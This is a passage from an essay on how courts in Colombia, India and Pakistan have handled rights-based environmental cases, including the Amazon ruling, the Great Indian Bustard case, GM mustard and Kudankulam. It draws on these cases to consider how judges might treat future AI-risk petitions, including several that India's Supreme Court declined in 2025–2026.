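According to Dejusticia's filing, Duque's government launched Operation Artemisa, a military campaign against deforestation, and cited the ruling as justification. The plaintiffs had asked for a plan, a pact and a moratorium, not for troops. But parts of the judgment could be read to support a military response. The judges had told the state to fill the vacuum left by the guerrillas and paramilitaries, and ordered the regional authorities to plan "police" measures. They had also given everyone 48 hours to do more, and sending soldiers is one of the few things a government can do quickly in a forest it doesn't control.

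Enforcement often fell on poor farmers. Small and medium-scale cattle ranchers in Putumayo told Lyons that military helicopters had dropped leaflets threatening to arrest anyone caught clearing forest for pasture. The ranchers had no subsidies for conserving the forest and no consistent help to farm differently. Lyons does not claim that the ruling caused the leaflets, but she worries that judgments like it expose poor farmers to new forms of criminalisation. Meanwhile, the government offered eight oil exploration blocks in Caquetá and Putumayo in 2019, a year after the court recognised the forest's rights.

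Lyons also attended a forum on the ruling near Mocoa, in Putumayo, in November 2018. An Indigenous elder from Leticia told the audience that he did not know why the organisers had invited him and that he had never heard of the decision until that day. Dejusticia likewise recorded in its filing complaints from Indigenous peoples that nobody had consulted them. Six Indigenous associations had written to the courts in 2018 in support of the young plaintiffs, but their support was no substitute for consulting the communities whose land the orders would affect.

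Easy standing contributes to this problem. Anyone can file a tutela, the procedure is fast, and the plaintiffs can be sympathetic, well advised and far from the people the remedy will burden. The court did order officials to involve local communities, but only after it had decided on the remedy. An AI case could go wrong in the same way. For instance, a judge who ordered urgent action against AI-assisted attacks might give a security ministry an excuse to expand surveillance of ordinary internet users who had no part in the case.

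### The forest since the ruling

IDEAM reports forest loss for the whole country and for the Amazon alone. Dejusticia's filing appears to mix the two, using national totals for 2018 and 2019 and Amazon totals from 2020, which would exaggerate any fall. The table gives hectares lost in the two years before the suit and the three latest years.

| Year | Colombia | Colombian Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 124,000 | 56,952 |
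| 2016 | 178,597 | 70,074 |
| 2023 | about 79,000 | 44,274 |
| 2024 | 113,608 | 77,124 |
| 2025 | 119,483 | 77,805 |

The figures for 2015 and 2016 come from the judgment, except the national total for 2015, which is calculated from the 44 per cent rise. The news site Análisis Urbano reported the Amazon figure for 2023. The rest come from, or are calculated from, AP's *Colombia's deforestation rises slightly as Amazon forest loss holds steady*.

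Colombia lost a third less forest in 2025 than in 2016, the year that prompted the lawsuit, but the Amazon, which the court had singled out for protection, lost 11 per cent more. The region's share of national deforestation rose from 39 to 65 per cent. Even in 2023, when national deforestation fell to a record low, the Amazon lost more than 44,000 hectares of forest. Blu Radio's *Amazonía* lists the five municipalities with the greatest losses in 2025, and the 2018 judgment had named all five as problem municipalities.

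Minambiente's *Informe de Metas Sector Ambiente PND 2022 2026* (2026), the environment ministry's report on its targets, puts progress on the national deforestation goal at 100 per cent. The goal was to cut annual deforestation by at least 20 per cent from its 2021 level of about 174,000 hectares, as Caracol Radio's *Deforestación en Colombia aumentó en 2025* (2026) explains. Colombia could therefore meet it while still losing about 139,000 hectares a year. This target came from the president's development plan, whereas in 2018 the court had ordered plans for zero deforestation.

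#### How much of this is the ruling's doing?

The ruling seems to explain very little of the change in deforestation. In 2021, three years into the court's supervision and with Duque still in office, national deforestation was only about 3 per cent below its 2016 level. It then fell by more than half in two years under Gustavo Petro, who took office in August 2022 and made the Amazon central to his environmental policy. His officials credited conservation payments, cooperation with rural communities and an end to policies that criminalised small farmers, in effect rejecting the approach that Duque had used the ruling to justify.

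Petro's policies cannot be the whole explanation either. National losses rose by 43 per cent in 2024, and Amazon losses by 74 per cent, under the same president and the same orders. Something outside the government's control must matter a great deal, and it is probably who controls the land. AP reports that land grabbing, ranching and clearing intensified after the 2016 peace agreement, when the FARC guerrillas left remote areas without anyone in charge. IDEAM still names illegal land grabbing, extensive cattle ranching and unplanned roads as the main pressures. The court correctly identified nearly all of these causes in 2018, but its orders went to ministries and town halls, which don't govern much of the land being cleared.

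Deforestation may have been worse without the case, and a national total can't rule that out. The better-supported effects are a presidential directive, workshops, and a tribunal that could call officials to account years later. These procedural effects may matter more under a hostile government than a friendly one. Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, campaigned on expanding oil and mining and promised to review several of Petro's environmental policies. He can replace the development plan and its 20 per cent target, but the 2018 orders also bind his ministries.

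## What did India's Supreme Court recognise in Ranjitsinh, and what has it changed?

India's Supreme Court recognised a climate right in a case brought to protect a bird, and the same judgment loosened the bird's protection. The Colombian judges had similarly given the Amazon rights that the plaintiffs had not requested.

### The petition and the first order

The Great Indian Bustard is one of the heaviest birds that can fly. The International Union for Conservation of Nature puts the number of mature birds at between 50 and 249, most of them in Rajasthan. The bird's eyes sit on the sides of its head, which helps it notice predators but not a power line straight ahead, and it is too heavy to swerve at the last moment. Rajasthan and neighbouring Gujarat also have much of India's best land for solar and wind power, which needs transmission lines.

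In 2019 M. K. Ranjitsinh and other environmentalists petitioned the Supreme Court under Article 32 for an emergency plan, a halt to new projects in and around critical habitat, the removal of power lines, turbines and solar panels there, and a committee to oversee the work. Their best evidence came from the Wildlife Institute of India, whose surveyors checked 80 kilometres of power line seven times in a year and found 289 dead birds of about 30 species. The institute concluded that the bustard would certainly die out unless someone urgently reduced the deaths at power lines.

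In April 2021, the Supreme Court of India largely agreed with the petitioners in an interim order, *M.K. Ranjitsinh & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors* (2021). It required low-voltage power lines in the bustard's habitat to go underground, along with high-voltage lines wherever a three-member committee found this feasible. Until then, the owners had to fit diverters, which make the lines easier for birds to see. The judges put saving the birds first "irrespective of the cost factor". The restrictions covered about 99,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Portugal.

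The judges warned in the same order that burying high-voltage lines needed case-by-case assessment and that they could not reach an "omnibus conclusion", but they adopted one for low-voltage lines. They also went further than their own specialists at the Wildlife Institute, who had recommended burying lines where technically feasible, or fitting diverters, in the priority habitat. The court extended the order to "potential" habitat, which is about six times as large.

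### The judgment of March 2024

Seven months after the order, three ministries asked the court to relax it. They argued that it was holding back the move away from fossil fuels, that nobody could bury high-voltage lines on this scale, and that the renewable energy ministry had not been heard. On 21 March 2024, in *M K Ranjitsinh & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors*, three Supreme Court judges led by Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud accepted most of these arguments. They withdrew the general restriction and appointed an expert committee to work out what should replace it.

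Before giving their reasons for this, the judges spent about ten pages on whether people have a right against climate change. They thought people had one even though India has no single climate statute. Under the constitution, the state and citizens must protect the environment. Nobody can enforce those articles directly, but earlier judges had used them to read a right to a clean environment into the right to life in Article 21. Chandrachud's bench reasoned that drought, heat, crop failure and disease threaten life and health in the same way.

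The judges also relied on Article 14, which guarantees equality. If climate change causes food and water shortages, poorer communities will suffer more than richer ones. People in the Lakshadweep islands are more exposed to rising seas than people in inland Madhya Pradesh, and the tribes of the Nicobar islands could lose a culture that depends on their land. The judges concluded from the earlier rulings, India's commitments and the scientific consensus that "there is a right to be free from the adverse effects of climate change". They added that courts must weigh this right against others, such as the right of local communities not to be displaced.

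The right-to-life argument would carry over to an AI risk claim more easily than the equality argument. The equality argument would help with harm that falls hardest on poor people, such as a cyberattack on public hospitals, but much less with a danger that threatens everyone equally.

The judges wrote in general terms that states owe their citizens a duty of care and must take effective measures to limit climate change. Their directions, however, concern breeding centres, predator-proof enclosures, restored grassland and a National Bustard Day. The judges did not order any ministry to cut emissions, write a climate plan or report to the court on one, whereas those in *Leghari* and the Amazon case had set deadlines for all the main departments.

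The court first used the new climate right in the government's favour, as a reason to lift an environmental restriction. The judges wrote that a court must keep the right in mind when a petitioner seeks an order that might interfere with it. They accepted an estimate that, without the solar and wind power from the bustard's habitat, India would need another 93,000 megawatts of coal power, which would emit 623 billion kilograms of carbon dioxide. A government defending against an AI risk claim could similarly argue that limits on AI would lead to deaths that better medicine could have prevented.

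### Judges, engineers and bird specialists

In 2024 the court explained the change partly as a lesson about expertise. The judges wrote that whether to bury the lines was a matter of environmental policy, and that a court that does not consult specialists risks "passing directions without a full understanding of the issue". This general caution is the nearest the court came to admitting that it had made a mistake in 2021. The final judgment of December 2025 repeats the passage only as a quotation from 2024.

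The correction was less expert than this suggests. The judges lifted the restriction before their new committee had met, relying on the government's affidavit, what they heard in court and a report by a technical committee that the power ministry had set up. Some of their reasons were careless. They wrote that underground cables are available only at 400 kilovolts, and then that 220-kilovolt lines already run underground in some places. They also repeated the government's point that bustard numbers began to fall in the 1960s, before the lines arrived. The lines could still be the biggest threat to the few birds that remain, and the Wildlife Institute had told a tribunal in 2019 that they were. The judges did not discuss that finding.

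The new committee had a much broader membership than the first. It included forest and wildlife specialists, a conservation group and officials from the environment and renewable energy ministries, with two invited members from electricity bodies. It held site visits and met power companies and local people. Its members could not at first agree on Gujarat, and they reported on that state only after the court told them to.

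On 19 December 2025, in *M.K. Ranjitsinh & Others v. Union of India & Others* (2025), two different judges of the Supreme Court of India adopted nearly all the committee's recommendations. The protected "priority" area is now 14,013 square kilometres in Rajasthan and 740 in Gujarat, together about 15 per cent of the area that the 2021 order covered. Inside it, nobody may build new wind turbines or solar plants of more than two megawatts, and new overhead lines, except small local ones, must keep to set corridors. Officials have two years to bury 250 kilometres of the most dangerous lines. Outside the priority area there is no general restriction on power lines. The new order is better designed than the first and in one respect stricter, since the 2021 order did not ban new turbines or solar plants anywhere.

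The judges upheld the committee's choices against both the power companies and the petitioners. When power companies challenged the two-megawatt limit, the judges called it "improper" to revisit an expert threshold without a compelling reason. They also refused the petitioners' request for another 657 square kilometres around Rasla, although a dissenting committee member had warned that leaving it out would cut two groups of bustards off from each other. The committee's majority had excluded most of the area partly because it was important for renewable energy and already had a dense network of power lines.

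That reason rests on a decision about how much bustard habitat to give up for electricity, which neither ornithologists nor engineers have special authority to make. In 2024 the court recognised that this was a policy question and sent it to a committee, but then treated the committee's answer mostly as a technical finding. The same could easily happen with AI. A committee would have to decide how much benefit to give up for a given reduction in risk, and its members would probably disagree about the size of the risk as well. Who sits on such a committee could matter more than anything in the judgment that creates it.

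The December judgment also ended the case. The judges made the environment ministry's inspector general for wildlife responsible for carrying out the recommendations, and scheduled no further hearings. The two-year deadline expires in December 2027, and anyone who thinks officials have missed it will have to go back to court.

### An opening for claimants, or an aside?

Many lawyers welcomed the right. Verfassungsblog's *India's New Constitutional Climate Right* (2024) called the judgment historic, despite some shortcomings, and Chhapolia (2025), in *A Breath of Fresh Air*, called it a landmark. According to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Constitutionalising Climate Action*, the ruling makes adequate climate measures a matter of rights rather than state policy, and gives claimants a strong basis for challenging laws that worsen the effects of climate change.

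Columbia Law School's *Pioneering Decision from the Indian Supreme Court* (2024) connects the climate right with *Kaushal Kishor*, an earlier ruling that people can enforce Article 21 against private parties. If that connection is correct, a claimant could use the climate right against a company, such as a frontier AI developer. However, the judges in *Ranjitsinh* discussed only the duties of states.

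On a sceptical reading, the judges did not need the right to decide the case. The practical problems with underground cables, the other causes of the bustard's decline and the need for expert advice would have justified relaxing the 2021 order on their own. That would make the remarks about the right *obiter*, meaning they bind later judges less firmly than the reasoning that produced the result. The final judgment supports this reading. Its two judges included the carbon emissions from coal among the main reasons for the 2024 change, but did not mention the right anywhere.

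The climate right did serve a purpose in the judgment, though. The 2021 order had relied on earlier rulings that Article 21 obliges people to protect species from extinction. By declaring a climate right under the same article, the judges could weigh one constitutional right against another, whereas the ministries had relied mainly on treaty commitments and engineering problems. On the whole, the sceptics describe the 2024 judgment better, but later judges can still build on it.

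The harshest criticism comes from Down To Earth's *Was there a judicial balancing between the Great Indian Bustard and solar*, which says the judges declared the right "almost as a footnote", with no targets, timelines or duty to report, and that a right without a remedy is "closer to a press release than a constitutional guarantee". It compares the ruling with *Urgenda*, in which the Dutch Supreme Court required the Netherlands to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020.

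Comparing Ranjitsinh with Urgenda is a little unfair, because Urgenda had sued for an emissions cut, whereas Ranjitsinh and his fellow petitioners wanted power lines moved. Neither their requests nor the ministries' grounds, as the judgment lists them, mention a climate right. It would have been strange for the court to set a national emissions target in a dispute between conservationists and the power sector. A fairer complaint is that this was a poor case for announcing a climate right, because no party had any reason to argue about what that right should require.

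### Making the right usable

The India Forum's *Towards Operationalising a New Climate Right for India* (2024) argues that Parliament should decide what the right requires, through legislation built from the bottom up that can balance several aims at once, as the court asked.

There is a good case for a framework climate law. Judges see climate policy through whatever dispute reaches them. *Ranjitsinh* was about transmission lines for solar plants, so the judgment has a chapter on the importance of solar power and very little on how to protect people from heat or floods. A framework law could put one body in charge, require regular reports and set a procedure for weighing climate against other aims. It would also make the next lawsuit easier, because Indian claimants currently have nothing as specific to enforce as the plan that Leghari relied on.

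Legislation would give Indian judges a standard to apply, but somebody would still have to make the government meet it, as Pakistan's neglected Climate Change Act shows.

#### Ridhima Pandey's case

A case before the Supreme Court could define some of what the right requires before Parliament acts. Ridhima Pandey, now an adult, was nine when she petitioned the National Green Tribunal, India's specialist environmental court, in March 2017. According to Climate Case Chart's *Ridhima Pandey v. Union of India*, she asked for a national inventory of emissions, a carbon budget and climate assessments of individual projects, and cited *Leghari* in support. The tribunal dismissed her petition in January 2019 because it saw "no reason to presume" that the government was ignoring the Paris Agreement, and she appealed to the Supreme Court.

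Her appeal moved quickly after December 2024, when the Supreme Court appointed two lawyers to assist it. In February 2025 the court made eight ministries parties to the case, complaining that they seemed to work in silos, and said existing environmental statutes needed to be examined with a view to adding climate duties. That July it gave the power ministry and two electricity bodies four weeks to submit a plan for cutting the power sector's carbon emissions, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Climate Change Obligations of the State*. Justice Shah took a similar approach in Lahore.

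Supreme Court Observer describes the case as building on *Ranjitsinh*. But Mishra and Siddiqui (2026), in *The Great Indian Bustard and climate rights*, point out that the orders do not expressly invoke the 2024 right and that the case is still pending. The older reading of the right to life was evidently broad enough for the judges to call in eight ministries without the new right. This could give AI claimants some encouragement, because a court would not first have to announce a right against AI harm. The difficulty is getting a court to take up the claim at all, and the same court has so far turned away petitions about AI.

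#### The court's mood in 2026

Under Chief Justice Surya Kant, the Supreme Court has been wary of stopping projects on climate grounds. ETV Bharat's *SC Refuses To Pass Any Order Related To Adani Group's Proposed Thermal* (2026) reports that in February 2026 his bench declined to act against a proposed coal plant in Uttar Pradesh before hearing from the state and central governments, and noted that the state might be short of power.

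The following month the bench heard a challenge to rules that let projects obtain environmental clearance after work has begun. The judges remarked during the hearing that India contributes "not even 10%" to global warming and that halting an activity in India "does no good" while other countries remain indifferent, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court weighs public good in post-facto environmental nod debate*. In July the court restrained the government from issuing new clearances of this kind, Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court restrains Centre from issuing fresh post-facto green clearances* (2026) reported.

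The argument about other countries would nonetheless greatly weaken the climate right if judges adopted it. Almost any single project adds a negligible amount to global warming, so nobody could use the right to stop one. A government that hosts little AI development could argue much the same about its contribution to AI risk. The usual answer is to look at the combined effect of many small contributions. Kant himself urged courts to assess cumulative harm in climate disputes, though he did so in a September conference speech rather than a ruling (Hindustan Times, *CJI Surya Kant urges courts to assess cumulative harm in climate disputes*, 2026).

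## How have these courts handled technologies whose dangers were disputed?

In the climate cases, the governments agreed that climate change was dangerous. A government defending against an AI risk claim would probably dispute the danger, and could find experts to support its position. Judges in Pakistan and India have faced similar disputes over an electricity installation, genetically modified crops and a nuclear plant.

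The judges usually turned to the precautionary principle. Its best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, does not specify how much evidence is needed to establish a threat or how drastic the measures against it should be, and judges have answered both questions very differently.

### The grid station in Islamabad

In January 1992, four residents of an Islamabad street wrote to the Water and Power Development Authority (WAPDA) to object to a high-voltage grid station planned next to their homes. They feared that its electromagnetic fields would harm people nearby, especially children. The economist Tariq Banuri passed the letter to judges of the Supreme Court of Pakistan, who treated it as a human rights case (*Shehla Zia v. WAPDA*, 1994).

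WAPDA replied that similar stations operated in crowded parts of four other cities without any reported harm. The water and power ministry added that the nearest live conductor would be more than 20 metres from the nearest house. The residents filed cuttings from *Newsweek*, *Nature* and other magazines, along with summaries of scientific studies. Their best evidence was a Swedish finding that children exposed to magnetic fields above 0.2 microtesla were 2.7 times as likely as other children to have developed leukaemia. But a law review article they relied on concluded that it would be "difficult and futile" to base significant regulation on the limited data available.

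The judges declined to decide who was right. They noted that WAPDA's studies were two decades old and the residents' were recent. They wrote that nobody had definitely shown that the fields do not cause cancer, and that the safest course was to avoid the danger, "if any". In effect, a few suggestive studies were enough to require WAPDA to show that its plan was safe.

The judges issued mild orders. They did not want to "scrap the entire scheme". With both sides' consent, they asked NESPAK, the state engineering consultancy, to examine the plan and suggest any economically possible changes. They told WAPDA to advertise all future grid stations and transmission lines and to give objectors a public hearing. They also said the government should set up a commission of internationally recognised scientists to approve new stations.

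Hassan, who represented the residents and chaired the *Leghari* commission two decades later, reprints the experts' report of June 1994, written by an engineer from NESPAK and a scientist from a Lahore institute. They called the evidence on health "incomplete and inconclusive" and then answered the easier question of whether the station would meet existing limits. They estimated a magnetic field of 1.1 to 1.5 microtesla at 20 metres, against a limit of 100 microtesla that an international radiation protection body recommended for the public. ESCR-Net (2015), relying on an email from the lawyer Ahmad Rafay Alam, reports that the authorities then allowed the station.

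The limits did not address the residents' best evidence. The predicted field was more than five times the level at which the Swedish researchers had found more leukaemia, and the recommended limit was 500 times that level. The two experts could have explained why the Swedish result was probably wrong, or why the limit was too generous, but they did neither in their conclusions. A judge hearing an AI risk claim could easily receive a similar report, certifying that a system meets an industry standard when the petitioner's complaint is that the standard ignores the danger.

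The report did not end the dispute. In a later disagreement covered by Dawn, apparently over the same station, a city official accused the electricity company of starting work without giving the Supreme Court four weeks' notice. The residents planned to return to court.

### Genetically modified mustard

The Indian litigation over genetically modified crops has lasted much longer. Gene Campaign, a non-governmental organisation, petitioned the Supreme Court in 2004, and the activist Aruna Rodrigues, after whom the litigation is often named, petitioned separately. Gene Campaign asked for a national policy and for a moratorium on trials and approvals until India had a sound regulatory system. A 2005 petition asked the court to block the release of any modified organism until independent bodies had tested it and published the results.

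The regulator is the Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee (GEAC), a body under the environment ministry. The table lists the main steps, most of them taken from the history in the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Gene Campaign & Anr. v. Union of India & Ors* (2024).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2006 | The court allows field trials only with the GEAC's express approval |
| September 2006 | The court tells the GEAC to withhold approvals until further orders |
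| October 2006 | The court permits experimental planting of a new mustard hybrid, DMH-11 |
| May 2007 | The court lets the GEAC consider new varieties of insect-resistant cotton, subject to toxicity checks, and sets a 200-metre gap between trials and neighbouring fields of the same crop |
| May 2012 | The court appoints a technical expert committee of six, which is to report within three months |
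| August 2013 | The court acknowledges the committee's final report |
| October 2022 | The GEAC recommends the release of DMH-11 with conditions, and the government accepts |
| July 2024 | Two judges disagree about whether the approval was lawful |

The court's technical committee found the regulatory system in "complete disarray", according to National Herald's *GM mustard*. When the judges asked years later whether the GEAC had reviewed the committee's report, the attorney general said it had not and had no legal obligation to.

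DMH-11, a genetically modified mustard, came from a plant genetics centre at the University of Delhi. Opponents argued that farmers would spray more herbicide because the crop could tolerate it, and that the crop might harm honeybees and India's native mustard varieties. India's Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee (GEAC) put off field demonstrations from 2018 to 2021, then approved the release in 2022 without any field study of the effect on bees. The approval required that farmers use no herbicide on the crop.

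Justice B. V. Nagarathna would have quashed the approval. She held that the GEAC had never determined whether DMH-11 was a herbicide-tolerant crop or what risks it would pose if so. Nobody had explained how officials would enforce the herbicide ban, or why the GEAC had suddenly reversed its position. The health ministry's research council had no representative at the decisive meeting, and the government had not consulted the mustard-growing states. She also objected that the GEAC had ignored the court's technical committee, which had recommended long-term studies covering several generations. Without those studies, she thought, the approval breached the right to a healthy environment and was unfair to future citizens.

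Justice Sanjay Karol upheld the approval. He thought the GEAC was an expert body and was entitled to take advice from other committees. In his view, the faults that the technical committee had found in the regulatory system did not by themselves make the approval unconstitutional. He considered a ban on herbicide-tolerant crops a policy decision that judges, working from documents and lawyers' explanations, were in no position to make.

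Both judges invoked precaution, but they disagreed about what kind of step the approval was. Nagarathna saw it as a release into the environment, so the studies had to come first. Karol saw it as a further stage of field testing, and reasoned that nobody can learn whether a plant is safe outdoors without growing it outdoors. A similar disagreement could arise if a company released an AI model gradually and studied how people used it. The company would call this testing, while a petitioner would say that the public was already exposed.

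The judges agreed that courts may review such decisions. They told the government to write a national policy on modified crops after consulting the states, farmers and experts, which Gene Campaign had requested twenty years earlier. They disagreed about the mustard, so they sent that question to the Chief Justice for a new bench. In the meantime, the government could not act on the approval, as SpicyIP's *(GM) Mustard and More* (2024) explains.

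### The nuclear plant at Kudankulam

The Indian judges were more deferential in 2013, when G. Sundarrajan challenged the Kudankulam plant, a nuclear power plant in Tamil Nadu that was awaiting commissioning. In *G.Sundarrajan vs Union Of India & Ors* (Radhakrishnan, 2013), they let the project go ahead, subject to 15 directions.

CounterPunch's *The Supreme Court of India's Judgment on the Kudankulam Nuclear Plant* (2013) reproduces two of the court's directions and argues, against most press coverage, that the court had not yet formally permitted the plant to start. The plant was not to operate until the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, the Department of Atomic Energy and the Nuclear Power Corporation of India had given final clearance and ensured the quality of its components. Only the board was a regulator. The department is the part of government responsible for nuclear power, and the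 corporation builds and runs the plant. Another direction included the corporation among the bodies that were to oversee the plant's safety.

*National Interest Trumps Human Safety* (Economic and Political Weekly, 2013) found the Supreme Court's directions in the Koodankulam case useful but its reasoning disappointing. *Supreme Court's judgment on Koodankulam worrying omissions*, published in the same journal that August, complained that the judges had paid no serious attention to a former head of the regulatory board, who was worried about the quality of components from the Russian supplier. If that is right, the omission is serious, because someone who has run the regulator is about as well placed as any outsider to question its judgment.

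On 11 July 2013, about two months after the judgment, the board cleared the first reactor for its approach to criticality, the step before a sustained chain reaction. Sundarrajan asked the Madras High Court to annul the clearance, arguing that the authorities had not complied with the directions. The High Court disposed of the case within three weeks, and he appealed to the Supreme Court, as Radhakrishnan recounts in a second judgment. Neither court stopped the plant. There was no commission or schedule of hearings to check on the directions, so Sundarrajan had to start new proceedings while officials were already moving to the next stage.

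### How much evidence triggered precaution

The residents in *Shehla Zia* needed only a file of magazine cuttings and a few suggestive studies. Anyone bringing an AI risk claim could match that evidence and would probably do much better. But the residents' evidence only had to justify a review and a public hearing. The same judges probably would not have cancelled the station on the strength of the Swedish study.

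Nagarathna was willing to take a more drastic step, but she did not rely on proof that the mustard was harmful either. Most of her reasons concern the GEAC's failure to investigate. She did consider the size of the possible harm, reasoning that economic or policy safeguards cannot make up for serious and irreversible consequences. That argument would suit a petitioner who fears an AI catastrophe, since the worst outcomes are by definition irreversible.

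Karol presumed that a policy decision is in the public interest unless the challenger proves otherwise, and he would interfere only if letting it stand would damage fundamental rights to an impermissible degree. Few AI risk claims could pass that test, because the evidence about catastrophe consists largely of forecasts, experiments and expert opinion.

His presumption applies only where a government has made a decision, however, and many governments have made none about severe AI harm. The Pakistani judges relied on a 1987 Indian case, under which a court may have no reason to interfere if a government considered the relevant factors and made a conscious choice, unless it acted in bad faith. If the government ignored those factors, the court may step in. WAPDA lost on this point because the judges found that it had planned the station in a "routine manner" without considering recent research.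 A petitioner would therefore do better to argue that a ministry never examined the evidence on AI than to argue that catastrophe is likely.

The weakness of that argument is that the ministry can then examine the evidence, write down its reasons and carry on as before.

Judges in the two countries also disagreed about relying on foreign research. The Pakistani judges thought a developing country could not afford its own studies and should use those from other countries. Nagarathna objected that the expert committee behind the mustard approval had relied entirely on foreign work, even though India's biodiversity and farming are different. The Pakistani view suits AI better, since people in different countries often use the same models. But a government could argue that foreign tests show little about how its own hospitals or power grid would cope with an AI-assisted attack.

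### When the judges stopped an activity

The clearest halt came in September 2006, when the judges told the GEAC to withhold approvals until further orders. Within three weeks they made an exception to let scientists plant experimental mustard, and within eight months they let the GEAC consider new cotton varieties. In March 2016 the Supreme Court of Pakistan similarly froze work on another Islamabad grid station, in a public park, while it waited for a report from the environmental protection agency, according to The Express Tribune's *SC stays construction of grid station at F-9 Park* (2016).

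These orders held back things that had not yet started. The 2006 order stopped the GEAC from approving anything new, but it did not affect modified cotton, which the government had approved in 2002. Kudankulam, too, was already built, with a great deal of public money spent on it. This pattern makes sense because temporarily halting a new project is less disruptive than shutting down something people depend on, and judges can lift the halt if the danger turns out to be small.

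This suggests that a petitioner might persuade a judge to suspend a ministry's planned purchase of a new AI system, or a pending licence for one, while experts examine it. It would be much harder to get an order against models that millions of people already use. In most countries, companies also release models without asking the state for permission, so there is no approval for a judge to suspend.

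Precaution is also harder to apply when stopping is itself dangerous, as the ministries argued in the bustard case. The judges in *Shehla Zia* weighed the possible harm to health against Pakistan's need for electricity, and Karol described the government's case for the mustard as a food security argument.

### Whether the experts settled the dispute

The experts in Islamabad took four months and didn't resolve the scientific question, but their report was enough to end that round of the case. It helped that both sides had agreed to the choice of expert, the question concerned one installation, and the engineers could compare their estimates with a published limit.

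The Indian technical committee had none of these advantages. It had to examine various issues raised in a set of petitions. After its interim report, one of its six members was replaced and the government filed objections to the report. The committee took 15 months, although the court had allowed three. Eleven years after it finished, the two judges disagreed about whether anyone had to follow its report.

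By then there were several expert bodies, including the GEAC, a sub-committee it had set up, and an expert committee it appointed in 2022, whose advice it accepted. Anyone who disliked one body's conclusions could cite another's. In July 2024 the judges told the government to check the records of experts who take part in such decisions and to deal with conflicts of interest. That would help with bias, but not with honest disagreement or the question of how much risk is acceptable.

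The delay helped opponents of the mustard and hurt the people who wanted to use it, because nobody could grow the crop commercially for most of two decades. Delay would often hurt an AI risk claimant, though. If no approval is pending and companies are free to release new models, they can keep doing so while a committee works on its report.

A court could reduce this problem by giving its experts a narrow question and a deadline, and by deciding in advance what happens if they cannot agree. The Pakistani judges partly did this when they made WAPDA hold public hearings until the government created a scientific commission, so that officials who delayed would still have to hear objections. That worked as an interim rule because hearings cost little and the judges knew whom to order to hold them. In an AI case, judges would also have to decide what the experts should measure, since there is no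 agreed limit like the one the Islamabad engineers used.

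## How have these courts answered petitions about AI so far?

Judges in the grid station and mustard cases could not tell how dangerous the technology was, so they appointed experts. India's Supreme Court has been less patient with petitions about AI. Between May 2025 and November 2026 it turned away at least six, mostly because the judges thought the government should deal with the problem, though they often agreed it was serious.

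The six petitions were about deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio), online threats, welfare and policing software, social media feeds and AI in courtrooms. None was about an AI-assisted epidemic, a loss of control over an AI system or anything else on that scale. This makes the refusals more discouraging for AI risk claimants, because much of the harm these petitions raised is already happening and is easier to prove than a future catastrophe.

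### Goswami and the government's own AI

In 2026 Narendra Kumar Goswami, an advocate who argues his own petitions, complained to the Supreme Court that the central and state governments were using AI in welfare, policing, surveillance and content moderation without a law designed to control it. The Free Press Journal reported that AI in these areas can affect people's access to food, health benefits, wages and pensions.

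Goswami wanted the court to declare this unconstitutional. According to Shrivastava (2026), in *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*, he also asked for:

- an expert committee, including the court's own nominees, to write guidelines within three months that would bind the government until Parliament legislated
- an interim bar on new high-risk systems without certain safeguards, such as a prior impact assessment and a named official responsible for the final decision
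- audits of the systems already in use, published within six weeks
- an affidavit from the central government disclosing every high-risk AI system that its ministries used or planned to use
- steps towards a comprehensive law on the state's use of AI.

Chief Justice Surya Kant heard the case on 13 August 2026 with Justices Joymalya Bagchi and V. Mohana. The judges opened by asking Goswami what they could do, according to The New Indian Express. He replied that he was pressing the request for the affidavit. Kant told him to send the whole petition to the government as a representation, a formal written request, and said the issue was highly technical ("We are not the experts") and a matter of policy.

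The court closed the case without expressing an opinion on the merits. It gave the ministries "liberty" to consider Goswami's suggestions, though they were already free to do so. He had sent them a representation six months earlier, in February.

Neither of Kant's reasons applies well to the affidavit. A ministry knows what software it has bought, and judges need no technical training to ask for a list of it. The court has ordered far more intrusive fact-finding. The judges may have seen the affidavit as a first step towards the rest of the petition, which did ask them to make law. If Goswami had asked only for the list, it would have been clearer whether the judges objected to disclosure or just to writing the rules.

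The remark about expertise is also hard to reconcile with the court's earlier practice. In the bustard and mustard cases, judges who lacked expertise appointed a committee, which is what Goswami wanted here.

Kant added that the court had already regulated AI in the judicial system comprehensively, but less than a month earlier the court's own AI committee was still accepting public comments on draft rules (Supreme Court of India, *Extension of time for submission of views/comments*, 2026). The court had also turned away a petition on that subject in December 2025, when the judges told Kartikeya Rawal, who wanted safeguards against AI-generated content in the courts, that they would handle the matter administratively (The Week, *SC declines PIL on regulating AI use in judiciary*, 2025). The judges were evidently willing to write technical rules on AI for an institution they run, so their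 main objection in August was probably about who should make the rules.

This was supposed to be the easier kind of AI case, since the state had itself chosen to use these systems.

### Bhasin and algorithmic manipulation

Puneet Bhasin, a lawyer and cyber expert, petitioned over how social media platforms and AI systems influence what people think and choose. According to The New Indian Express' *SC to hear PIL seeking right to mental sovereignty & cognitive autonomy*, she argued that platforms record people's behaviour, build profiles from it and arrange each person's feed so that the next action feels freely chosen. Existing law protects the body, property and data, but does little to address this kind of influence.

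Bhasin asked the court to declare that Article 21 includes "mental sovereignty", which would cover protection from covert nudging, a right to deliberate unassisted and a right to know about recognised cognitive risks. The petition also proposed a committee under a retired Supreme Court judge to recommend a framework within six months. The government would then only have to consider making a law.

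Justices Bagchi and Mohana, who had both sat on Goswami's case, declined the petition on 30 November 2026. Bagchi said that any source of information, "be it an AI or a book", intrudes on a person's thinking. If he meant that the two are much alike, a fairly good answer is that a book doesn't record its reader's behaviour and rearrange itself accordingly. But the judges decided the case on other grounds. They called the issue one of "seminal importance" but thought it was complex and needed legislation, so the government should consider it "in the first instance", according to Roy's *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation*.

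The judges were slightly firmer with the government than in August. They directed the authorities to examine a representation Bhasin had sent six weeks earlier and take appropriate steps in accordance with law, according to Hindustan Times' *SC rejects PIL seeking recognition of mental sovereignty as fundamental right*.

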